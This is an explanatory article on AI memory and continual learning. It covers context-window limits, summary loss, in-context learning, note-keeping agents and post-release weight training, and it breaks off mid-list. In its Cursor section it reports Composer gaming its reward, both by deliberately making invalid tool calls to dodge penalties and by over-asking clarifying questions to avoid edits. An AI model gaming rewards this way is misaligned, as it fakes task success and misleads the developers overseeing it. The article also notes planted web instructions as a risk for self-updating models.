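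Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, describe the limit as a hard wall. They filled the context window of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with facts of about 27 tokens each. It could take 7,000 of them, but at 8,000 the prompt exceeded the 200,000-token limit and the request failed. They call this ceiling fundamental because attention computation grows quadratically. The limit did apply to that model, which Anthropic has since retired, but the company's current models have room for about 36,000 such facts. The architecture does guarantee that every extra token adds to the computation needed for later ones, so some length will always require more computation than anyone wants to pay for, but the architecture doesn't determine what that length is.

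### Do models use everything in the window?

Zahn and Chana were surprised to find that Claude could recall thousands of similar facts with almost no errors. They had expected the facts to interfere with one another. Each fact was an invented laboratory result linking a numbered compound and target to a value such as 47.3, and they asked Claude for particular values. It answered every question correctly with sets of 10 to 7,000 facts, except at two sizes, where one run in five dropped to 97%. It also answered every question correctly on 1,000 facts about gene variants that differed only in the mutation.

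OpenAI's older GPT-4o did far worse. With 1,000 facts it scored 93% in one run and 0% in the other four, and with 3,000 it scored 0% in all five. Both sets would have fitted easily into its context window of 128,000 tokens. Zahn and Chana suggest that the cause was a hard limit or systematic refusal, and a jump between 93% and 0% does look more like the effect of an auxiliary factor than like forgetting.

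Looking up a value is also an unusually easy use of a long text, because the question contains the exact names that identify the fact. Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models on passages of ordinary prose and found that they often missed information in the middle. Zahn and Chana saw no such dip, and think their structured facts may be easier to find. Having a fact in the window is still not enough for the model to use it well: on questions that required chaining several facts together, keeping all the facts in the context gave a score of 31.6%, compared with 78.9% for Zahn and Chana's own retrieval system. Anthropic's warning about long contexts still covers its newest models, though it gives no figures.

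### What do summaries lose?

Developers who don't want to pay for a long context, or who have filled the context window, can use compaction, which replaces the older turns with a summary.

Zahn and Chana measured the damage from compression in two experiments. In one, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 laboratory facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then asked about 20 of them. It answered 8 correctly and reported the other 12 as missing rather than inventing answers. That is a 60% loss, but with only 20 questions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The target length also left only 1.5 characters per fact, and a number like 47.3 takes four. No summary could have kept everything, and it is surprising that as many as 40% of the facts survived. The original facts filled only about a quarter of the context window, so a real product would have had no reason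 to compress them.

The other experiment is closer to real work. Zahn and Chana scattered 20 decisions through an 88-turn conversation about a software project, mentioning each one once. All of them went against the usual default, for example a limit of seven retries instead of three. They then summarised the conversation, continued the work, summarised the summary, and so on:

| Text available to the model | Total compression | Decisions it still got right |
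|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | None | 100% |
| After one summary | 9× | 91% |
| After two | 17× | 62% |
| After three | 31× | 46% |

Losing a rule is more dangerous than losing a number because the loss is harder to notice. If someone asks for a missing number, the model can reply that it doesn't have it, but nobody asks about a forgotten rule, so the model returns to the default with no sign of doubt. A few rounds of summarising could easily erase the user's correction about pnpm, and the model would then go back to npm, the default.

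Zahn and Chana report that compression loses facts in four leading models and call the loss architectural. That is right if they mean the design of the memory system, but the loss is not a limit of the network's architecture, because the same weights got every decision right when the software supplied the full conversation. Developers can also reduce the loss without changing the model. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, they can keep recent turns word for word, or write their own summary instructions if the standard ones drop something important. A harness can also save decisions to a file before compression, or search the old transcript if it still has one.

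Zahn and Chana's remedy is to store each fact as a separate database record and look it up by an exact key. This method scored 100% in both experiments, but they also designed the tests. Ordinary retrieval did just as well on their main collection of up to 10,000 facts, and fell to 20% only on documents that were almost identical to one another.

### Is it like amnesia?

People with anterograde amnesia keep their old memories and can hold a conversation, but they can't form lasting new memories. A bare call to a model is much like this. The model knows a lot up to a certain date and manages well within a conversation, but it can't access anything from that conversation in the next one. The comparison with *Memento* also shows the danger of relying on notes, since anyone who can edit them can mislead the reader.

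In one respect, a frozen model retains less than a patient with amnesia. Henry Molaison, the best-known such patient, practised tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having tried it before. The practice had changed his brain, whereas a frozen model's weights stay the same no matter how many conversations it has.

In other respects, the comparison understates what models can do. A patient has to look through a notebook page by page, while a model can take in hundreds of pages before every reply. Models can also share and restore memories in ways a patient cannot. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes notes that several agents can use at once, with a log of which agent wrote each one and the option of returning to an earlier version.

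Some of a model's forgetting is deliberate, unlike amnesia, which is an injury. For example, the same model may serve both sides of a lawsuit, and neither side would want its questions carried over into the other's conversations.

For some users, the harder problem is getting a product to forget. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a note that ChatGPT saved from it. OpenAI tells people who want to remove a fact to delete the saved note and the original chat, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days.

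## How much can a model learn while its weights stay fixed?

A model with frozen weights can get better at a task within a conversation. If a prompt reads "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", a capable model will probably continue with "maison" without being told to translate into French. This is called in-context learning, and it attracted wide attention after Brown and colleagues (2020) described it in OpenAI's GPT-3. Anything else a frozen model learns depends on in-context learning, because notes and documents can affect the model only once they are in its context window.

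### What happens when examples enter the context?

The network processes examples like any other text, so attention at later positions can draw on them. It is hard to explain why this improves the next answer.

Olsson and colleagues (2022) traced part of in-context learning to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern by copying. Suppose a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" appears again. A head in an early layer has already marked each position with the token before it. The induction head attends to the position marked "Captain", which holds "Okafor", and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. This mechanism explains copying better than it explains translation. Other researchers have compared in-context learning to Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the prompt to infer what kind of text it is continuing, or to gradient descent,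 the method that adjusts weights during training.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, took the comparison with training further. In each layer, attention passes its output to a small conventional network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Write A(x) for attention's output at token x without the context, and A(C, x) for its output with the context C. Leaving out some details of real layers, the context has exactly the same effect on the result as changing W by

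ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

This is easy to check with single numbers in place of the vectors and the matrix. If W is 3 and the context raises attention's output from 2 to 4, the result rises from 6 to 12. Without the context, W would have to be 6 to produce 12, and the formula gives that increase of 3.

Dherin and colleagues confirmed the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. They also trained a copy of the model on the examples from the context. The weight changes from training and those equivalent to the context reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the designs behind Gemma and Llama, two widely used families of open models. In one test,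 they prompted Gemma for a Mars weather forecast by a slightly annoyed robot. When they removed the prompt and altered the weights to compensate, the model assigned almost the same probability to each token of the forecast as it had with the prompt.

A frozen model's weights stay fixed because the computer never makes the change in the formula, and calculating that change requires running the model with the context first. The change is also different for every token. For example, if the context raised attention's output from 2 to 5 at the next token, W would have to be 7.5. The formula holds even for a network with random weights, which learns nothing useful from examples, so it can't explain why trained models learn from them so well. The equivalence does show that text in the context can affect an answer as strongly as retraining, for as long as the text is there.

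### Can a frozen model learn on the job?

A lesson outlasts the conversation only if the harness saves it. Tablan and colleagues measured how much this helps on 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents. In each task, the agent talks to a customer, played by GPT-5.2, and has to make the right changes to a bank's database. It can search about 700 documents containing the bank's rules. A program grades all but one of the tasks by comparing the final database with the correct one.

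The agents attempted all 97 tasks in each of four rounds. The baseline agent could search the documents but kept nothing between attempts. A second agent learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote a note for next time. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The notes were rules about what to do in a given situation, and the agents had to search for them themselves in later conversations.

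| Model and feedback | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no notes | 0.064 | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, right-or-wrong verdict | 0.103 | 16 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 0.170 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no notes | 0.248 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 0.397 | 62 |

For Mistral Large, an open model from a French company, success rose to 1.6 times the baseline with verdicts and 2.6 times with corrections. These averages understate the effect because they include the first round, when the agent had no notes on the task. With corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 solved tasks in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and Sonnet went from 26 to 48. No agent could have shown this improvement on the standard version of the benchmark, which erases everything between attempts.

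The obvious objection is that the agent received the answers and then faced the same questions again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also found that the notes help other models. Mistral Large scored 0.289 with Sonnet's notes, well above its score with its own, and Sonnet scored 0.314 with Mistral's. This doesn't rule out the objection, because a note that contained the answer to a task would also help another model.

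In the first round, the agents did about as well as the baseline agents, even though by the end of it they had notes from dozens of other tasks and the baseline agents had none. Lessons from one task apparently did little to help with others. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules, and they may be right. Still, the experiment mainly shows that a frozen model can learn to handle situations it has met before, and handling familiar situations is a large part of many jobs.

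The verdict-only result is smaller but less open to the objection, since nobody gave that agent the answers. The agent solved 5 tasks in the first round and 14 in the fourth, and its average gain over the baseline was 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.2. Tablan and colleagues didn't try verdicts alone on Sonnet, because of the cost.

There are two reasons to expect less in practice. All three authors work for The Memory Company, and the memory system they tested, Spark, is the company's own product. The feedback in the experiment was also noiseless, while real customers often say nothing, complain about the wrong thing or discover a mistake months later. An agent that writes down a false rule could keep applying it until someone notices.

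### When does changing the weights work better?

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience gained after release, by whatever mechanism. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods for it, all applied to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model goes through a series of K stages, and after each one it takes the tests for all of them. If R(i, j) is its score on stage j after training up to stage i, with i = 0 before any training, then

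backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), for k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), for k = 2 to K

Backward transfer measures how scores on earlier stages change by the end of the sequence. If the model scores 70% on finance just after the finance stage and 40% at the end, finance contributes −30 points. In a network whose weights have changed, a large loss like this is called catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer measures whether earlier stages help with a stage the model hasn't trained on yet, so memorising answers doesn't raise it.

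Two of the methods keep the weights fixed and improve the text placed before each question. GEPA rewrites an instruction and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE edits a growing list of tips. Four methods train all the weights: SFT on correct answers, GRPO on rewards for correct answers, SDPO on the model's own better and worse answers, and SDFT on correct answers with a pull towards the model's previous version. The last two, Cartridges and In-place TTT, compress material into a small set of extra or temporary weights. They held up fairly well but added little new ability.

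In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared during the biology stage. ACE also improved quickly and then fell back. Only SDFT finished at or above its starting scores in all three subjects.

Anyone who had saved the finance prompt could have restored the score immediately after the collapse, because GEPA's finance skill was in the prompt and the weights never changed. The study carried a single prompt from stage to stage, but a harness could keep a separate prompt for each subject and pick the right one.

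Saving old prompts wouldn't have helped in a test that measured accuracy on later years. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. ACE improved on past years but failed on future ones, and GEPA added generic advice on financial analysis that made its forecasts worse. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from roughly 50%, the level expected from guessing, to about 62%. But fewer future years were left to test as training went on, so the 62% figure rests on the least data. Training the weights didn't always help, since SFT stayed near chance and GRPO got worse.

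GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, worked best on facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. It learned the most new facts, though its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, the most reliable method in the other two tests, had a larger drop on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO was the only weight-training method whose scores on changed and unchanged facts didn't move in opposite directions. Putting a fact into the weights also doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that training on a bare statement mostly teaches a model to recite the fact, while training on varied restatements cuts the gap between reciting and using it from 27.4 points to 5.4.

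Text also helped on chains of tasks in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A list of tips raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the smaller model's weights raised its success rate from 0% to 40%, but it was trained on recordings of a stronger model's successes, not on its own experience.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. That seems right for Qwen3-8B, which ran without a chain of thought. A larger model might write much better instructions for itself, but the study tested one only on the Gmail tasks, where its tips did help. The results suggest that text works well for specific facts and procedures, and that updating the weights works better for faint patterns spread over thousands of examples, which are hard to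 put into words.

### Could a frozen model imitate a learner?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that no amount of text in a context window can replace learning in the weights. He has in mind something more ambitious than picking up a bank's rules. His examples include AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, and a teenager who becomes a world expert over twenty years. Both acquire new ways of thinking about their subject, build further ones on top, and discover things nobody showed them. Byrnes doubts that a frozen model could do this even if its training consisted of watching such a learner improve. His argument goes roughly like this:

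1. The learner improves through millions of changes to its weights, many of which build on earlier ones.
2. The imitator's weights are frozen, so it has to reproduce the effect of those changes using only what it computes from its context.
3. It can reproduce a few such changes this way, but in practice not millions.
4. So it may copy the learner at stages it saw in training, but it won't keep improving as the learner would.

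By this argument, a model could imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because its training text includes people at both stages. It couldn't imitate Joe spending years building a field that nobody has written about. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it, by searching through every possible program for one that behaves like him, but a real transformer can imitate him only as well as its architecture allows.

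The first premise is true of AlphaZero by design, and plausible for people. The second follows from freezing the weights, as long as "context" includes any notes the model writes. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

One argument for the third premise is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can do only a little learning. Dherin and colleagues show that a simplified attention layer with hand-picked weights can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. A network with 80 layers might therefore carry out about 80 steps in a pass, however many examples the context contains. Critics of Byrnes reply that a model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so a model that writes a million tokens can do a million passes in sequence, with later passes using conclusions it wrote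 down earlier.

Byrnes imagines training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, removed, and then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model would fail to answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. A student who spends months on the books can follow the later chapters because studying the earlier ones has changed her brain. The model, however, starts every pass with the same weights and has only one pass to make sense of all this before producing the next token. In Byrnes's view, its own notes don't help because they are just more textbook for it to make sense of.

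This conclusion seems premature. Some explanations are much easier to use than others, and developers could train a model to write explanations that work well for it. The key-value cache also lets the model reuse some earlier computation at each new token. However, what a late layer works out about one token can reach the early layers at the next token only through the choice of which token to write. The critics concede that current models are poor at building up new concepts this way. But whether enough information can get through despite this limit has to be tested, and nobody seems to have run Byrnes's experiment.

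Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested whether language models with no knowledge of computers could write new Python programs from examples in the context. The models were trained on English text from before 1931, and the largest had 13 billion weights. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small edits to the examples. In the most impressive case, the prompt included a function that encoded text by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

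That is far from learning to program, and similar models trained on the modern web did much better. The result favours Byrnes only weakly, because the models were small by current standards, they had a few examples instead of a textbook, and their scores rose slowly but steadily with size. Levine and colleagues also found that their filter had missed some later text, since the model had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, so later text may have contributed to even the small successes.

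Other critics cite experiments in which researchers train a transformer on records of another program learning a game, and report that the transformer has learned how to learn. Byrnes thinks most of these experiments show only that the transformer has learned how to play the game. Similarly, someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game's final boss, and then beats it in two, has learned how to beat the boss. A better test would cut off the records while the original program is still improving and check whether the transformer overtakes it. One critic offered a graph as evidence that a transformer had done this, but withdrew the claim after Byrnes pointed out that the transformer had probably seen more of the original program's progress than the graph showed.

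Another critic trained a small network to imitate 50 steps of a standard rule for choosing between slot machines, and the network kept learning up to the 100th step. This shows that a frozen network can continue a learning process beyond the length it trained on. However, the rule only needs to track the number of tries and the total payout for each machine, which is far less than the millions of changing weights in Byrnes's examples.

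*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar distinction, suggesting that learning in the weights could form abstractions that the model didn't have before. Byrnes's third premise is best read as a prediction about practice, because in principle a model that can write and reread unlimited text can carry out any computation, including every step of AlphaZero's training. Byrnes grants this, but replies that following the steps wouldn't make the model understand the game. That may be true, but it changes the question from what the system can do to what counts as understanding.

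### Is "prosaic" continual learning enough?

Some people accept much of this but think it hardly matters for most work. They expect long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation to do the job of continual learning without a breakthrough in updating weights, and call this prosaic continual learning. In this approach, the model finishes each task by writing a few short notes that always stay in its context, such as "this client prefers German", and a longer record to look up when needed.

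The limit on space for notes looks manageable. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day in total, that takes 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes, shorten them and keep adding to them.

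Keeping the raw experience would take far more room. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and eight months of it would take 10 billion. If text and audio are enough, around 40 million tokens might hold several months. For now, the model has to select what to keep, which is the weakest part of the plan. After three rounds of summarising, Zahn and Chana's model got fewer than half of a project's decisions right.

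Choosing what to write down is hard because the model has to predict what a fresh copy of itself won't know. Supporters think developers can train this skill directly by letting a model finish a task and write notes, giving the notes to a fresh copy, and rewarding the model according to how well the copy does. The copy would face both similar and unrelated tasks, so that it also learned when to ignore the notes, and a penalty for length would keep the notes short. The plan is plausible, but its supporters present it as a sketch and haven't tested it.

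They also concede that notes mainly supply information and that greater general ability would still come from new models, but they doubt that most jobs need more than notes between releases. On-the-job learning, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers a major ability that models lack, would then mostly mean remembering how a particular company does things. Supporters also argue that even AI research may need few new concepts, because models already know so much of the existing science. Byrnes replies that people shut away for a century with no outside help would invent new sciences, and he doesn't believe models with fixed weights would, even if they could keep notes.

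### What does a frozen model lack?

A frozen model can learn facts, rules and procedures from its context, and it can pick up a pattern from a few examples. If the harness saves the lessons, they can last for months and pass to other models. Tablan and colleagues' results are enough to show that these systems can learn, even if most of the improvement came from corrections to repeated tasks.

Henry Molaison got better at mirror drawing through practice alone, but a model with fixed weights does not improve this way. Notes can make up for this when someone can state the lesson, but they work less well for skills that are hard to describe, such as judging from an annual report whether a company will do well.

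No one yet knows whether a frozen model could master a deep subject absent from its training. Evidence from small models suggests that it would struggle, but doesn't show that the obstacle is permanent. A fair test would repeat Byrnes's experiment with a model as capable as today's best, which would require training one from scratch on text with a whole branch of mathematics removed.

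## Do the weights have to stay fixed after release?

Developers can keep training a model's weights after release, using the same methods as before, as Cursor's frequent updates show. Most still freeze the weights, for reasons that include unsolved research problems and the price of hardware.

### How does Cursor update its models?

Cursor first tried this on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

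0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the training favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) shows that users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The gain came from leaving out bad ones.

Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, goes through a longer cycle:

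1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens, and turns their responses into rewards.
2. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights to earn more reward, and adjusts them.
3. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, in case it has become worse at something.
4. If the results are good, Cursor gives the new version to users and starts again.

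The five-hour cycle is deliberately short because the method improves a model using samples of its own behaviour, and samples from an older version are a less reliable guide. The method also needs many users because their reactions are so noisy that progress can be detected only in large batches of them.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The retrained model's code stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but the results show that a commercial model can improve from use between releases.

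The model also learned to game its rewards. Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

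Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. That may be true in the long run, but both tricks appeared in a system that was already learning from real users.

All users share each update, so Composer still doesn't learn one company's habits. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to learning on the job.

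### Why do most developers freeze the weights?

The best-known technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, which the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. *Always-On Agents* (2026) attributes it to new training overwriting the internal representations that solved old tasks. For example, suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. Now train it only to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second input is zero, so training changes only w₁, which rises to 3, and the network now outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would produce both correct outputs, but training on the new example alone leaves w₂ at 1.

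So the network has room for both answers, and forgets one because it practised only the other. The simplest remedy, called replay, is to mix old examples in with the new ones. Another is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

F_i estimates how much the old tasks depend on weight i, and λ sets how strongly to protect those tasks. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on forgetting and its remedies. In one set of experiments, models with 1 to 7 billion weights lost knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as they trained on new tasks, and the larger ones lost more. In another, a small amount of replay and a carefully chosen learning rate let a model with 10 billion weights learn a new body of text with almost no drop in performance on the old one. Forgetting therefore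 seems manageable when a developer has the old data and supervises the process, but it is much harder to manage when the model has to learn without supervision from whatever a customer types.

Another technical problem is that one customer provides very little to learn from. Goedecke points out that in 2023 many people expected companies to fine-tune models on their own code, but companies mostly abandoned the idea because fine-tuning didn't reliably teach a model how the code works. If deliberate training can't do this, automatic training on a user's conversations probably can't either. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can also produce models with different abilities. A developer can discard a bad run before release, but if a model updated itself for each customer, someone would have to do this for every copy.

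The main economic reason to keep weights fixed is that many users can share one copy. Giving each active user a private copy of the 70-billion-weight Llama would take two H100 chips per user. A cheaper method is to train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, for each user, which leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 needs 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than the full matrix. Users could then share the original weights and keep their own adapters. But unlike written notes, an adapter may not work with the next model, so a company that had trained one for six months could lose everything the adapter had learned by upgrading.

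Developers also freeze weights as a precaution. Today, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page works only if a model reads it while it has access to something valuable. If models learned from what they read, an attacker could plant the instruction widely and wait for one of the affected models to gain access to someone's payments. Goedecke also mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users got to post racist messages in 2016. Hou and colleagues report that even training on a sequence of harmless new tasks can erode a model's safety training and its ability to follow instructions. A developer would therefore have to repeat its safety tests after each update, and for each customer's copy if the copies differed. Better learning algorithms would not remove the need for these tests, because a model that learns well can also learn the wrong thing.

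### What happens when a model learns twenty facts in a row?

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues measured forgetting by teaching a small open model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts one at a time (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026). One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained an adapter on each fact alone and merged it into the weights before starting the next. At the end, they asked the model new questions about the first nineteen facts, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

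| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Repeating a bare statement of it | 1% |
| Imitating answers written in advance by a copy that had the fact in its prompt | 13% |
| Writing its own answers and matching that copy's probabilities | 27% to 31% |
| Training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences | 46% |

With a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% for bare statements and 36.8% for varied examples. Another experiment suggests that this gap comes from how the model learned the later facts, not from varied examples storing a fact more firmly. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, followed by ten more, and varied the two stages separately. When the ten later facts came as bare statements, the model answered 9.0% of questions about the first fact if it had learned that fact from a bare statement,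 and 7.8% if it had learned it from varied examples. When the later facts came with varied examples, the scores were 47.8% and 44.2%. One possible reason is that repeating a single sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied text, but O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this.

The model often kept some trace of a fact it could no longer use. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact it had learned from a bare statement, but the log-probability it assigned to that statement had kept a median of 69% of the increase from training. Most of its wrong answers contained a fact it had learned later. The old facts may be recoverable, though nobody has yet recovered them.

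The most worrying result is that training the model on the twenty facts damaged its other abilities. Even with varied examples, its average score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. That is a large loss for twenty facts, especially since the original model could answer 91% of questions about those facts, under more lenient marking, when the relevant fact was in its prompt. But the experiment was deliberately harsh. The model was small, most of the facts contradicted what it already knew, and it was never retrained on the old ones. The study shows that the obvious method works badly, but it doesn't establish how well the best method could work.

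### Can a model change its weights while it runs?

Google's Titans has a small network inside the larger one that serves as its memory. As the model reads, it produces a key k and a value v for each token, as attention does, and trains the small network M to return the value when given the key:

S_t = η S_(t−1) − β ∇‖M_(t−1)(k_t) − v_t‖²

M_t = (1 − α) M_(t−1) + S_t

The ∇ term is the gradient, the direction in which M's error rises fastest. Surprising tokens produce larger gradients and change the weights more than tokens M already predicts well, which hardly change them. β sets the step size, η sets how much of the change from recent tokens carries over, and α sets how quickly old memories fade. Before release, the rest of the network learns to choose the keys, the values and these three rates. It then stays frozen, so only the memory's weights change during use. Unlike a key-value cache,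 the memory stays the same size however much the model reads.

Hope, the successor project, has a memory that also adjusts how it computes keys and values. It replaces some ordinary layers with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds, so that slow blocks can preserve the new material that fast ones pick up. In one test, Google's researchers had models learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, from text in their context. A standard model largely lost the first language when it started on the second. A model with three speeds of memory did almost as well as if it had studied only one language.

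The largest Titans experiment used 760 million weights and 30 billion tokens of text, a small fraction of the trillions of tokens used to train a commercial model. For Hope, the researchers also converted an existing Llama 3 model and trained it on 15 billion more tokens. Nobody has shown publicly that either design works at the scale of a flagship model. Serving either one would also be awkward, because each conversation would have its own changing memory weights. The operator would have to save or wipe them when the conversation ends, and if they were wiped, the model would not remember that conversation in the next one.

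Other researchers update ordinary models during deployment. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that collects an agent's experiences, trains an adapter on them in the background and loads the result into the running model. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had to obey a set of complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them and changed tactics as the agent improved. After 100 scenarios, the best version with updated weights resisted 75.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for an agent that only had past examples in its context and 27.2% for one that had not adapted. That score includes scenarios the agent had trained on. On scenarios it had not yet reached, the figures were 61.2% with updated weights and 28.3% with examples in context. This was a prototype tested on one skill, but it ran on only two H100s.

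Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, some graded answers and the ability to run itself. Without any training, the model worked out what was going wrong and edited the weights directly, which raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on six image benchmarks from 7% to 70%, although it had found the fault using only mathematics problems in text. A 2-billion-weight model from the same family made no edits, so the ability seems to depend on size. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, quotes the paper's description of the separation between training and use as "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". For the 27-billion-weight model, this separation was largely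 a matter of permission, since few products let a model open its own weight files.

Even so, the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to stay frozen between releases, and Fan and colleagues still described freezing as the norm in November 2026. Goedecke guesses that OpenAI keeps training its models in the background, partly on users' conversations, and occasionally releases a snapshot under a new version number. If so, OpenAI does roughly what Cursor does, but more slowly, and its models still don't learn the job of any particular customer.

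### Does continual learning need different algorithms?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field has gone wrong by treating learning as a phase that ends. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the big world hypothesis, which says that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and needs constant updating. Retraining on a bigger dataset wouldn't solve this, because no dataset covers everything an agent will meet. They want to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

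Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. It works like ordinary training, except that it regularly resets a few of the network's least useful units to keep fresh ones available. Its designers aimed it mainly at loss of plasticity, a different problem in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. A network can keep its ability to learn and still forget what it learned before, so fixing loss of plasticity doesn't necessarily fix catastrophic forgetting.

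Loss of plasticity seems to affect language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers on a series of languages and found that they eventually became less able to adapt to new data. Larger models stayed adaptable for longer, but a model ten times as big would last less than ten times as long. The problem appeared even when the mix of languages stayed the same. Developers can avoid it by training a new model from scratch every so often, which suits the current release cycle but wouldn't suit an agent meant to learn for decades.

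This supports Sutton and Javed's claim that standard methods will not be enough for learning that never stops. But Cursor already gets some of the benefit of continual learning with fairly standard methods, so some useful kinds are possible without new algorithms.

### Is a frozen model unable to be conscious?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel draws a much bigger conclusion from frozen weights. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that no system with the fixed structure of today's models can be conscious. The argument concerns how scientists could test a theory of consciousness. The theory predicts what someone is experiencing from data about their inner workings, such as a brain scan, and the experimenter infers the same thing from behaviour, such as a report of seeing red. If the two disagree badly enough, the theory is wrong. Simplified, the argument runs:

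1. A scientific theory of consciousness must be falsifiable, and its predictions must not simply restate the behaviour used to test it.
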